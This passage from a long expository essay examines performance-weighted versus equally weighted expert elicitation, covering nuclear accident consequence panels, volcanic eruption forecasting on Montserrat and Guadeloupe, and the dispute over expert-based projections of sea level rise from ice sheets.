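where σ is the spread, *x* is the distance from the reactor, and *a* and *b* are coefficients. An uncertainty analysis of the code needs distributions for *a* and *b*. But nobody can measure a coefficient directly, and an expert who thinks the formula is wrong has no sensible way to say what its coefficients should be.

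The organisers therefore asked only about quantities that somebody could measure in principle, such as the spread of a plume at a given distance. The experts didn't have to accept or even know either code's models, and both commissions could use the same answers. Cooke and Goossens recall that the institutes that built the models of radioactive transfer through soil, plants and animals could not supply anyone able to quantify the uncertainty in the models' coefficients. Measurable quantities also make seed questions possible, since a coefficient has no true value to compare with an expert's range.

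The analysts then had to work backwards from the answers to the coefficients, which they called probabilistic inversion. A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose the experts' pooled answers are that the spread 1 km from the reactor is equally likely to be 100 or 200 metres. At 10 km, they give a 20% chance to 400 metres, 60% to 800 metres and 20% to 1,600 metres. If *x* is in kilometres, *a* is simply the spread at 1 km. The spread at 10 km is about four times as large if *b* is 0.6, and about eight times as large if *b* is 0.9. This leaves four possible pairs of coefficients:

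| *a* | *b* | Spread at 1 km | Spread at 10 km | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 100 m | 400 m | 20% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 100 m | 800 m | 30% |
| 200 | 0.6 | 200 m | 800 m | 30% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 200 m | 1,600 m | 20% |

Only the first pair produces 400 metres and only the last produces 1,600, so each must have a probability of 20%. The two pairs with a spread of 100 metres at 1 km must add up to 50%, so the second pair has a probability of 30%, and the same reasoning gives the third pair 30%. A large *a* therefore tends to go with a small *b*. If the analyst drew *a* and *b* independently, each pair would have a probability of 25%, and the extreme spreads at 10 km would come up too often.

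The real calculation involved continuous distributions at several distances. *Probabilistic Accident Consequence Uncertainty Assessment Using COSYMA* (Jones, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2001) describes a program, PARFUM, that laid a grid over the plausible values of *a* and *b*. It ran the formula at every grid point, then assigned probabilities to the points so that the results matched the experts' distributions as closely as possible. A later program, PREJUDICE, replaced it and also accounted for how the answers at different distances were related.

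The experts may expect plumes to spread in a way that no values of *a* and *b* can reproduce exactly, and the formula could easily be at fault when that happens. The method seems to have worked well for wet deposition, at least. Harper reports in *Probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* that when the team put samples of the inferred coefficients back through the model, the results closely matched the experts' pooled distributions.

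The experts also had to say how quantities depend on one another. The analysts asked them to suppose that one quantity was above their median for it, then give the probability that a second quantity was also above their median. An answer of 50% means that knowing whether one is high or low doesn't help predict whether the other is. The calibration score doesn't test these answers.

### The dispersion and deposition panels

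Each of these panels had eight experts. The dispersion panel answered 77 questions, most about the concentration of material in the air. In a typical question, the experts estimated the concentration along the centre of the plume at five distances, given the wind speed, the change of temperature with height, the roughness of the ground and the height of the release. Other questions concerned the concentration off to one side and the spread of the plume.

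The deposition panel answered 87 questions about how material leaves the air. For dry weather, the codes use a deposition velocity, which is the rate at which material reaches a surface divided by its concentration in the air above. The experts estimated this velocity for iodine and for particles of five sizes, on city surfaces, meadows, forests and human skin. For wet weather, they estimated what fraction of the material a given amount of rain would remove.

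The experts were very uncertain, as the equally weighted pools show:

| Quantity | 5% quantile | 50% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition velocity of iodine on a meadow, wind of 5 m/s | 0.0095 cm/s | 1.22 cm/s | 20.8 cm/s |
| Deposition velocity of 1-micrometre particles on a meadow | 0.0054 cm/s | 0.11 cm/s | 2.6 cm/s |
| Share of iodine removed by 0.33 mm of rain in 10 minutes | 0.24% | 6.2% | 40% |

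For iodine on a meadow, the top of the range is about 2,200 times the bottom. The deposition experts used many different models, but most of the dispersion experts took their medians from the Gaussian plume model, in which concentration falls off from the centre of the plume in a bell curve. If that model is biased, the experts who relied on it are probably biased in the same direction, and no set of weights can fully correct for this.

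Dispersion is a good subject for seed questions because scientists can run tracer experiments. They release a known amount of a harmless gas detectable at very low concentrations, record the weather, and measure how much reaches samplers downwind. An analyst can describe the release and the weather to the experts, ask what a given sampler recorded, and check their answers. The samplers measure the same quantity that the code needs, though the plume from a real accident could differ, for instance by being much hotter.

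The dispersion panel had 23 seeds. The deposition panel had 19 for wet weather and 14 for dry weather. The dry-weather seeds were measured deposition velocities, and they matched the targets less well because the measurements did not cover the combinations of substance, wind speed, particle size and surface that the study needed.

Cooke and Goossens later published calibration scores for seven sets of seeds from the joint study. The "best expert" is the one with the highest product of calibration and information:

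| Subject | Seeds | Performance-weighted pool | Equally weighted pool | Best expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric dispersion | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Dry deposition | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Wet deposition | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Transfer to animals | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Transfer through soil and plants | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Doses inside the body | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
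| Early health effects | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |

For dispersion, the performance-weighted pool was much better calibrated than the best expert and somewhat more informative than the equally weighted pool (1.09 against 0.86). The equally weighted pool's calibration was still acceptable, since its score of 0.15 is above the usual warning level of 0.05.

Equal weighting did badly for dry deposition. All but one of the 14 true values were above the pool's median, so the panel as a whole underestimated how quickly material settles. Even if those 13 values were all below the pool's 95% quantile, the calibration score would be only about 0.002. A code with this bias would tend to predict too little contamination on the ground near the reactor and too much in the air farther away.

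Performance weighting avoided the problem by giving one expert all the weight. That expert was well calibrated on the seed questions, but relying on one person for so many targets is uncomfortable when the only evidence for doing so is 14 questions that don't quite match the targets.

For wet deposition, the best expert scored only 0.01, but the performance-weighted pool scored 0.25. This was partly because the pool was less precise, with an information score of 0.45 against 0.73 for the equally weighted pool. Performance weighting usually narrows the final ranges, but here it widened them on the seed questions.

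The table probably makes performance weighting look better than it is, because the analysts used the same seeds to choose the weights and to score the pools. Equal weighting had also done well on dispersion in two earlier Dutch panels with 36 seeds each. The equally weighted pools scored 0.71 and 0.32, and the first was slightly better calibrated than the performance-weighted pool from the same panel.

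### What the other panels' seeds revealed

For early health effects, averaging the experts' judgments gave a more reliable result than any of the experts did alone. The best expert had a calibration score of 0.0001, while even the equally weighted pool reached 0.07. The pool was more reliable because its distributions were very wide, and its information score was only 0.16.

On soil and plants, all four experts and both pools failed. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had chosen both the experts and the seeds. A second look at the data produced no satisfactory explanation, and Cooke and Goossens attributed the failure to bad luck and the small number of experts. Bad luck alone is not a very convincing explanation for scores of 0.0001. It seems more likely that the experts shared a mistaken assumption or that the seeds did not suit their knowledge.

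Performance weighting could not help this panel, because it had no good expert to favour. But without the seed questions, the panel's pooled distributions would have looked as trustworthy as any others.

The panels on radiation from deposited material and on late health effects do not appear in the Delft database of studies with seeds, so they probably had none. Seeds for late health effects would have been hard to find. The main evidence on radiation and cancer comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, and it could not have supplied seeds because all the experts used it to make their estimates.

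The lack of seed questions matters most where the experts disagree. Goossens and colleagues show eight experts' estimates of how many people would die of leukaemia within 40 years of a given radiation dose. The medians were close together, but two experts set the low end of their ranges far below the others', and those two largely determined the bottom of the pooled range. Without seed questions, no one could check whether those two were too cautious or the other six were overconfident.

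The pooled 90% range for the lifetime risk of dying from thyroid cancer after a dose of 1 gray ran from about 7 in 100 million to 7 in 100. (The gray is the unit of absorbed radiation; a whole-body dose of about 3 or 4 grays, received quickly, kills roughly half of adults.) A range this wide may accurately describe what the panel as a whole believed, but it is little use in planning for an accident.

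### Equal weights in the final results

Although most of the panels had seed questions, the sponsors used equal weights in the final results. Goossens and Cooke explain that the sponsors wanted the pooled distributions to include different approaches to modelling, and that the project was not meant to compare weighting schemes. In a later review, they cite the joint study as an example of weighting with a political aim.

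The Delft team also calculated performance-weighted results for dispersion and deposition, and the European Commission published them in a companion report in 1995. According to Goossens and Cooke, the resulting ranges were narrower. But when Jones and colleagues analysed the uncertainty in COSYMA, they used the equally weighted distributions from the main study.

At a calibration threshold of 0.05, the equally weighted pools passed Cooke's own test of acceptability for dispersion, transfer to animals, doses inside the body and early health effects, but failed it for dry deposition, wet deposition, and soil and plants. The sponsors could therefore have kept equal weights for most of the panels that had seed questions and reconsidered them for deposition, where the performance-weighted pools passed.

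In 2013, the NRC's *Synthesis of Distributions Representing Important Non-Site-Specific Parameters in Off-Site Consequence Analyses* turned the experts' original answers into inputs for a newer version of MACCS. The Sandia National Laboratories team again weighted the experts equally, because it saw "no basis for considering the opinion of one expert more credible than another". This is hard to accept for the panels with seed questions, because the seed scores are evidence about which experts to believe, even if there are reasonable grounds for distrusting the scores, especially for dry deposition.

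Most experts had not given a minimum or maximum, so the Sandia team set the minimum at half the 5% quantile and the maximum at twice the 95% quantile. This roughly matched the answers of the experts who had given limits. The shortcut is sensible, but it means that a rule of thumb determines the most extreme values, which can matter a great deal in a safety study. The NRC intended the distributions for a project that included its analysis of a prolonged loss of power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

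One reviewer of the COSYMA work objected to combining the experts' answers before running the code. The reviewer wanted the analysts to run each expert's distributions through the code separately and combine the results at the end, which would keep each expert's view of the whole problem intact. Jones and colleagues tried this for part of the food-chain model and found that it made very little difference to the uncertainty in the results or to which inputs mattered most.

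### The procedures guide of 2000

The European and American teams had to agree on how to run a panel before running any together. In the interview with Nane and Hanea, Cooke recalls "a complex mating ritual" between them. The teams revised their protocol during the work, and the European Commission published the final version in 2000 as its official procedures guide. Cooke says the guide standardised the methods, and he credits the nuclear work with developing probabilistic inversion and ways of asking about dependence.

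Cooke and Goossens summarise the usual sequence of a study and refer readers to the guide for the full design. The analysts first test the questions on one expert to find any that are unclear. All the experts then meet to discuss the issues, practise on about five seed questions, and see how the scoring and weighting work. An analyst then interviews each expert alone. A session should take no more than half a day, and experts start to tire after about two hours.

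The guidance says that if an expert says "I don't know that", the analyst should reply that nobody does, and that a very uncertain expert should give a very wide range. If an expert asks whether an answer looks all right, the analyst should decline to comment. Most of the studies in the Delft database took between one and three person-months of work, and Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that leaving out the seed questions would save some of that work.

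### NUREG-1150 and the SSHAC process

The joint study took much of its procedure from NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 assessment of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. The NUREG-1150 analysts discussed the physical processes with each expert at length, recorded the reasoning, and averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights. They relied on careful preparation to get good judgements and did not use seed questions to check the results.

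American practice on earthquakes moved further away from scoring. In 1997, the NRC published guidance from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) on estimating how strongly the ground might shake at a site. In a SSHAC study, evaluators collect the available data and models and question the specialists who support each one. An integrator, either one person or a small team, then constructs a distribution meant to represent the centre and range of views in the informed technical community. The integrator can weight experts unequally, but by judgement rather than by score. The NRC kept this general approach in its 2012 and 2018 guidelines.

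There are good reasons to work this way. Nuclear plants have to withstand shaking that a site might experience once in 10,000 years, so there are few known answers from which to write closely matched seed questions. Specialists often disagree about which model to use, and skill at giving quantiles for smaller earthquakes may not show who is right. Discussion can also reveal problems that a formula using only seed scores would miss, such as an expert overlooking a dataset or two apparently independent models relying on the same measurements.

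A regulator also has to defend its decisions in public. A distribution that reflects the whole field is easier to defend than one that comes from a single expert, as the performance-weighted results for dry deposition did.

Cooke and Goossens classify this approach as a census of opinion and describe agreement on how to represent a community as the weakest kind of consensus and the easiest to reach. They argue that an analyst who doesn't score the experts can never validate them or the combination of their judgements. They say the experts they worked with overwhelmingly supported being tested, although project sponsors sometimes worry that experts will refuse.

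The dry deposition panel is good evidence for performance weighting. An accurate summary of what its eight experts believed would have underestimated nearly all of the measured velocities. A SSHAC integrator, whose job includes examining the data, might have noticed this by comparing the experts' estimates with the measurements. The integrator would then be using the measurements much as Cooke uses seed questions, but without a fixed rule for how much they should change the weights.

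## Weighted forecasts during the eruption on Montserrat

The nuclear panels had weeks to work out their answers, and their sponsors then chose equal weights. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, volcanologists used performance weighting during an eruption, while officials waited for advice on where people could safely live.

### The dispute on Guadeloupe

The idea came out of an earlier crisis on the nearby island of Guadeloupe. La Soufrière, a volcano there, began to explode in July 1976 after a year of increasingly frequent earthquakes. The authorities feared a repeat of the 1902 eruption of Montagne Pelée on Martinique, which killed as many as 29,000 people within minutes, mostly with pyroclastic flows (avalanches of hot gas and ash).

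The main question was whether magma was rising, which might lead to a similar disaster, or whether the explosions were only groundwater turning to steam, which would be much less dangerous. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs what the scientists told the prefect, the French government's representative on the island.

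Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a Paris geophysics institute, saw no sign of magma. He reassured the prefect in July and left for Ecuador. On 10 August, a visiting volcanologist from Trinidad estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or 12.5% overall. Scientists then found what looked like fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant new magma. On 15 August, the prefect ordered about 73,600 people to leave, and a day later put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

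Tazieff came back at the end of the month and contradicted the other scientists. No large eruption followed, and nobody died. The glass turned out to come from deposits of an eruption in 1530. The evacuation lasted four to six months and cost roughly $342 million.

Tazieff was right about the outcome, but one outcome is weak evidence about who judged the odds better. Sparks and Aspinall (2004), in *Volcanic Activity*, think the more cautious scientists better understood how little anyone knew. The dispute also did lasting damage to trust. According to Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, a few strongly opinionated experts turned the debate into a contest between opposing "truths". Many people still think political motives inflated the risk assessment.

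In 1994, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed using the classical model in the next crisis of this kind. Each scientist would answer separately, and officials would receive one pooled distribution instead of several competing opinions.

### Seed questions written in the first weeks

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, then home to about 12,000 people, began erupting in July 1995 after about 400 quiet years. Lava emerged in five phases between then and February 2010, according to Wadge, Voight and colleagues in *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*. The lava piled up in a dome over the vent, and the main danger was that part of the dome would collapse and send a pyroclastic flow into a populated valley.

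The scientists disagreed about what the volcano would do next, and the team kept changing as visiting specialists came and went. Aspinall (2006) describes in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* how the organisers hurriedly wrote a small set of seed questions. One was about the percentage of deaths that pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide, and another was about the published cost of a well-known evacuation. Aspinall says the questions were meant to test how people reasoned about volcanic hazards, not how much science they knew.

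In Hanea and Nane's classification, these seed questions are retrodictions from an adjacent subject, a type they call a last resort. The organisers had little choice, because the volcano had been quiet for four centuries and few questions about it had known answers.

Over the following decade, more than 70 scientists and technicians worked at the observatory, and nearly all of them answered the seed questions. The best performer's weight was 48,000 times the worst performer's. Aspinall found that the people involved in a study are more comfortable with smaller differences, which an analyst can get by lowering the "power" of the calibration test. The test then treats the experts as if they had answered fewer seeds:

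| Share of the seeds counted | Highest weight compared with lowest |
|---|---|
| All | 48,000 to 1 |
| Half | 174 to 1 |
| One third | 27 to 1 |

Counting fewer seeds has a good statistical justification if the seeds are correlated, but Aspinall did it mainly so that people would accept the results. The adjustment also helps overconfident experts. In the earlier example with Experts A, B and C, counting a third of the seeds would raise the calibration score of Expert B, whose ranges missed six answers out of ten, from 0.0018 to 0.17. With no cut-off, B's weight would rise from 0.5% to about 20%, because B's narrow ranges still have the highest information score.

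On Montserrat, lowering the power widened the pooled distributions, because more of the group's extreme values counted. Aspinall defends this as a conservative picture of how uncertain the scientists were as a group.

The procedure was fast enough for an emergency. In 1995 and 1996, the team could often ask the experts the seed and target questions in about an hour and process the answers in another, according to Hincks and colleagues. The procedure also gave a say to local technicians, who often knew the eruption better than the visitors did but whose views a more hierarchical team would probably have ignored.

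### From a collapse to a risk figure

The first forecasts were event trees, which start from the present state of the volcano and split into possible next steps, each with a probability. The eruption might stop or continue, for example, and if it continued the dome might keep growing or explode. The last branches separated pyroclastic flows that stayed in the Tar River valley, on the uninhabited eastern side, from flows to the north or west. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its end. The scientists revised the tree as the eruption developed, with new elicitations in March and August 1996.

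On 25 June 1997, the dome collapsed three times in 20 minutes, and a pyroclastic flow killed people inside the exclusion zone. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, count 19 deaths and say that the volcano killed nobody in the years after June 1997. Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge (2009), in *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat*, give 21 deaths for the whole eruption. The other two people must therefore have died earlier, unless the two counts define a volcanic death differently. The authorities had already closed the area where the 19 died, so a better forecast of where the flows would go might not have saved them.

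The first comprehensive risk assessment followed in December 1997. A panel of scientists, which became the Scientific Advisory Committee in 2003, usually met every six months. It estimated the probabilities of about 10 to 30 scenarios, typically for the next 12 months. Each forecast was valid only until the next significant event at the volcano, because such an event would change the conditions the scientists had based their answers on.

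The Belham Valley shows how a probability became a risk figure. By 2002, the dome had grown so much that scientists feared it would collapse to the northwest, towards homes in the lower valley. Sparks and Aspinall describe how the panel worked out the risk for the next six months:

1. From earlier flows and computer models, the panel judged that a collapse of 3 million cubic metres or more would probably reach the lower valley, and that one of 10 million would reach the sea.
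2. The panel members estimated the chance of such a collapse, allowing for the direction in which the dome was growing, the effect of heavy rain, and the possibility that the eruption would stop or the dome would collapse some other way. The analyst pooled their answers using the weights.
3. Historical records showed that pyroclastic flows kill about 90% of the people in the areas they hit.
4. A computer ran thousands of simulated six-month periods, drawing each uncertain quantity from its distribution. This is a Monte Carlo simulation.

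Sparks and Aspinall do not give the panel's probability of a collapse, but invented numbers can show the arithmetic. Suppose the pooled chance of a large collapse to the northwest is 1%, the chance that the flow reaches a particular house is 50%, and the resident is at home 60% of the time. The resident's risk of death over six months is then

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.0027,

or about 1 in 370. The risk is proportional to the probability of a collapse. If the pooled 90% range for that probability ran from 0.2% to 5%, the resident's risk would run from about 1 in 1,850 to 1 in 74. The experts' weights could therefore make a large difference to the final figure if the experts disagreed.

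Individual risk doesn't show how many people might die at once, so the panel also calculated societal risk, a curve showing the chance of at least 1 death, at least 10, at least 100 and so on. In the invented example, if 50 people were at home in the path of the flow, there would be a 0.5% chance of about 45 deaths.

The panel's real curves showed that evacuating the lower valley would cut societal risk by a factor of ten, to below the risk from hurricanes and close to the long-term risk from earthquakes. The authorities evacuated the area on 8 October 2002. On 12 July 2003, a huge part of the dome collapsed to the east and removed the threat, and the residents returned in August. The evacuation may still have been the right decision, since the panel had forecast only a chance of a collapse to the northwest.

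The forecasts and the official zones were usually less closely linked than this. The volcano observatory, not the advisory committee, gave day-to-day advice and recommended changes to the hazard level, which was the main signal for restricting access. Aspinall and Wadge say few if any zone decisions can be traced to specific advice from the committee, though most were consistent with its risk levels. Officials gave the committee no formal explanation of their decisions, and there was no agreed level of tolerable volcanic risk on Montserrat or anywhere else. Officials liked a chart that compared individual risks, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed in the next year, with those of everyday hazards and jobs.

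### How the forecasts turned out

Aspinall and Wadge report a check of 110 scenario probabilities against what the volcano did. The check used the Brier skill score, which comes from weather forecasting. If a forecast gives an event probability *f*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score for that forecast is

*B* = (*f* − *o*)².

A lower score is better. The skill score compares it with the score of a baseline forecast:

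skill = 1 − *B*/*B*(baseline).

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, zero for one that is no better than the baseline, and negative for one that is worse. Slides from a talk by Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, give the counts for all the forecasts and for the life-critical ones, from which the figures for the rest follow:

| | Forecasts | Better than the baseline | Share |
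|---|---|---|---|
| Life-critical | 75 | 61 | 81% |
| Other | 35 | 23 | 66% |
| All | 110 | 84 | 76% |

Both the slides and the 2015 chapter put the share for life-critical forecasts at 83%, but 61 out of 75 is 81%.

These results are encouraging, but how impressive they are depends on the baseline, which the chapter calls "uninformed" without giving its probabilities. One of the committee's forecasts gave a 34.1% chance that the next significant development within a year would be a return of lava. Against a baseline of 50%, this forecast would have a skill of 0.53 if the event did not happen and −0.74 if it did. With that baseline, any forecast on the right side of 50% has positive skill, so anyone who gave every rare disaster a 10% chance would nearly always have positive skill. A baseline taken from the past frequency of each event would be much harder to beat.

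Counting successes also leaves out their size. A forecaster could narrowly beat the baseline many times and do terribly on the few occasions that mattered most. The 14 life-critical forecasts that failed to beat the baseline included some important life-threatening scenarios, which Aspinall takes as a sign that the experts were cautious.

Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the size and intensity of their scenarios. This is reassuring, though Aspinall and Wadge had both taken part in the assessments.

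The check doesn't show whether performance weighting helped, because neither the talk nor the chapter gives the scores that equal weights would have earned on the same 110 forecasts. If the experts' individual answers survive, an analyst could pool them again with equal weights and apply the same formula, with no new elicitation. Without that comparison, the Montserrat record is evidence that a group of well-informed scientists could beat a simple baseline, which they might have done with any reasonable weights.

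### What other weights did to the answers

In November 2007, seven volcanologists met in Bristol to work out what scientists on Guadeloupe could reasonably have concluded in 1976. They gave probabilities for 62 items, such as detecting sulphur dioxide if magma was rising. Hincks and colleagues combined these in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked causes and observations from which a computer can calculate the probability of an eruption.

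Given the observations available on 31 August 1976, the network gave about a 50% chance of no eruption in the next three months and about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption or blast. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evidence could have supported the evacuation. However, the experts knew how the crisis had ended and admitted that they could not fully recreate the knowledge and attitudes of the time.

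The analysts used equal weights because the group was small and its members had different specialisms. Aspinall, who ran the session, also tried weights based on his own view of each person's experience and knowledge of Guadeloupe, with the highest about 4.5 times the lowest. In his notes, *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis* (2007), he described the differences in the results as "generally very small". This shows that modest changes in the weights had little effect, but it isn't a test of performance weighting, because the weights did not come from seed questions.

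On one question, about the chance that unreliable tiltmeters would record strong tilting if the ground was deforming, the experts split into two camps. According to the notes, the median pooled with equal weights matched nobody's view.

At Vesuvius, experts used the classical model and a computer simulation to estimate which areas pyroclastic flows would reach in a moderately large explosive eruption. Aspinall's slides divide the surroundings into five sectors. The median probability was between 92% and 95% for four of them. For the fifth, it was 45%, with a 90% range from 10% to 84%. The slides give only one pooled answer for each sector, so they don't show how much the weights mattered, though the weights could have made the most difference in the fifth sector.

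The same slides include a case outside volcanology where weighting had a large effect. Six experts estimated the number of deaths at issue in a Kuwaiti claim for reparations after the first Gulf War, and their best estimates ranged from 13 to 2,874. Equal weighting gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range of 18 to 400, while performance weighting gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54. The United Nations commission that judged the claim rejected this form of evidence as "not actual data", so better weights would not have settled the claim.

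### Objections from volcanologists and social scientists

Aspinall acknowledges that calibration is harder to justify in volcanology than in a field like meteorology. He answers that the analyst can limit the differences between the weights until the people involved accept them. This may well make a study run more smoothly, but it does not make the seed questions more relevant to the target questions.

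The two sets of questions on Montserrat also differed in form. For a seed question, an expert gave a range for a quantity, such as a cost in dollars, and the true value fell inside or outside it. For a target question, the expert estimated the probability of an event and gave a range around that probability. The range for the lava forecast was 6.3% to 66.1%, which no one could check afterwards, because lava either returns or doesn't, and neither outcome shows what the probability was. The seed questions therefore tested a skill that the forecasts only partly required.

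There is evidence that volcanologists find it difficult to estimate the probability of an eruption. In 2011 Amy Donovan, a geographer, and two colleagues, a psychologist and a volcanologist, surveyed scientists at volcano observatories (Donovan, Eiser and Sparks, 2017, *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*). They asked respondents for the chance of a major eruption at their own volcano within 3, 30 and 300 years, and for the period in which an eruption was certain or had an even chance. Of 70 respondents, 71% gave answers that were inconsistent in some way. For instance, it would be inconsistent to give a 1 in 10 chance of an eruption within 30 years but an even chance within 20. Some respondents were uncomfortable giving any number.

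The survey was informal, without the group discussion or facilitator that the Montserrat panel had, so its results probably make experts look worse than they would in a formal elicitation. The results could even support scoring, since scoring is meant to find the scientists who handle probabilities well. But questions about past deaths and costs would not have exposed this kind of inconsistency. Scoring each scientist on many short-term forecasts, such as whether the number of earthquakes next week will exceed some level, would be a better test.

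Another concern is that the experts can influence one another. Aspinall argues that keeping answers semi-confidential protects scientists who would hesitate to state their views in front of politicians or journalists, and limits the influence of people who enjoy publicity. But the experts still discuss the evidence before they answer, and a persuasive argument can move them all in the same direction. Hincks and colleagues suspect this happened in Bristol, where a discussion of research done after the crisis may have affected the answers about earthquakes moving upwards.

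The committee published its reports within a few weeks, including a long version with the full technical analysis. But event trees for the public usually left out the ranges around the probabilities, because Aspinall thought the ranges would make the trees too complicated for most people. His concern is reasonable, but leaving out the ranges made the forecasts look more certain than they were, and false certainty had caused much of the damage on Guadeloupe.

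Aspinall's 2013 talk ended with a list of unresolved issues. One was whether the facilitator or the organisation that needs the answers should choose the seed questions. Another was whether to use optimised weights, equal weights or weights that keep a minimum number of experts in the pool.

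## Ice sheet and sea level projections to 2100 and beyond

The Montserrat panel usually forecast 12 months ahead. In 2010, Willy Aspinall and the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber began using the same method to estimate how fast melting ice sheets would be raising sea level in 2100, and a larger study later extended the estimates to 2300. The seed questions still had to come from measurements that already existed or soon would, so the method had to assume that experts who scored well on them would also be better at judging events a century or more away.

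### What the ice models left out

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica hold about 99.5% of the world's glacier ice, enough to raise sea level by some 65 metres. They lose ice through surface melting, which depends mainly on air temperature, and through discharge, the flow of solid ice into the ocean. Discharge is much harder to model. Much of the ice in West Antarctica rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them. If warmer water thins the shelves, the ice could speed up, and past some threshold the retreat might sustain itself. A more speculative idea, marine ice cliff instability, is that tall ice cliffs without a shelf would collapse one after another.

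In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, left rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level projections (de Vries and van de Wal, 2015, *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*). Observations couldn't fill the gap, because satellites had monitored whole ice sheets only since 1992 and neighbouring glaciers often responded differently to the same conditions. But engineers planning sea walls still needed some estimate of how high the sea could rise.

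### Thirteen experts and four seeds

In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) invited 26 leading specialists to give quantiles for how fast each ice sheet (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica) would be raising sea level in 2100. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. The performance-weighted total had a median of 5.4 mm a year, with a 5% chance of more than 17.6 mm a year.

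Planners need to know the total rise, not the rate in one year. Bamber and Aspinall therefore assumed that the rate would climb in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year in 2010. If the rate in 2100 is *r*, the rise over the 90 years is

90 × (0.9 + *r*)/2 mm.

A rate of 5.4 mm a year gives 28 cm, and a rate of 17.6 mm a year gives 83 cm. These totals are almost the same as the published median of 29 cm and the upper end of the published 90% range, which runs from 10 to 84 cm.

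The weights came from only four seed questions, and Bamber and Aspinall acknowledge that more would have been desirable. With four seeds, an expert whose ranges miss two of the true answers, one on each side, still gets a calibration score of 0.25. The best possible score is 0.84. Four seeds can expose an expert who is nearly always wrong, but they can't do much more than that. (In *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the list of studies has a 2012 ice-sheet panel with 10 experts and 11 seeds, which may be a different round of the work.)

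Weighting made a large difference on one of the other questions, whether the recent loss of ice was a long-term trend or natural variation. Equal weights gave a long-term trend a probability of about 60% in both surveys, while performance weights gave it 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012.

### The dispute over 84 centimetres

De Vries and van de Wal reanalysed the answers and got a 95% quantile of 53 cm instead of 84 cm. They objected to several steps in the original analysis, and their objections vary in strength.

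They were right that the analysts' own assumptions strongly affected the upper end. Bamber and Aspinall had fitted a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, to each ice sheet's three pooled quantiles. A lognormal variable can't be negative, but an ice sheet can gain ice and lower the sea. The distribution therefore needs an offset:

*Y* = τ + *e*ˣ,

where *Y* is the rate of sea-level rise, *X* is normally distributed and τ is the lowest possible rate. The experts had not given a value for τ. When de Vries and van de Wal chose it so that the curve passed exactly through all three quantiles, the 95% quantile for the total rise became 117 cm. When they set it at −3 mm a year for every ice sheet, the figure was 70 cm.

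The total rise also depends on the assumption that the rate increases linearly. If the rate rose with the square of time, slowly at first and then faster, the same 17.6 mm a year in 2100 would give a rise of about 58 cm instead of 84 cm.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that their software fitted the lognormal without needing a separate decision about τ. The software's fit still rests on an assumption, and other reasonable choices change the result by tens of centimetres. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* (2017) found a similar sensitivity for Antarctica. The projections depended considerably on whether the analysts treated the experts' answers as uniform, beta or normal distributions, especially in the tails.

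The critics proposed a weaker alternative, which gave every expert equal weight and looked at the spread of their answers at each quantile separately. At the 95% quantile, the middle of the spread was 53 cm, and half of the spread lay between 38 and 77 cm. The critics said this method kept the level of consensus in the analysis.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied that the critics had only averaged quantiles in an unusual way, and that averaging quantiles is usually poorly calibrated in expert panels. Their proof is flawed because it treats the curve that the critics fitted to the experts' answers as flat, although the answers were in ascending order and the curve therefore slopes upwards. But their objection is essentially right. The 53 cm is roughly the upper limit of an expert in the middle of the group. When experts disagree as much as these did, the group's 95% quantile should be higher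 than that, just as the pooled range for the two dike experts had to reach the pessimist's figures.

The experts had rated their own expertise in the survey, but the analysts never used those ratings. De Vries and van de Wal had also written, incorrectly, that the weights drew on them.

In *Response to commentary*, de Vries and van de Wal (2016) pointed out that only 5 of the 13 experts had received more than a negligible weight, which the original paper hadn't discussed. This is a fair complaint about a paper that presents its results as the view of a field, particularly when four seed questions determined the weights. They also reported that they couldn't reproduce the published pools, even the equally weighted one. They described that pool as a simple arithmetic mean of the experts' answers, which probably explains why they failed, since the classical model averages the experts' distributions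 and not their quantiles.

Their most useful point was that nobody had asked the experts about the total rise by 2100. One extra question would have shown whether the experts believed the total calculated from the rates, the straight line and the fitted curves.

### Twenty-two experts and two warming paths

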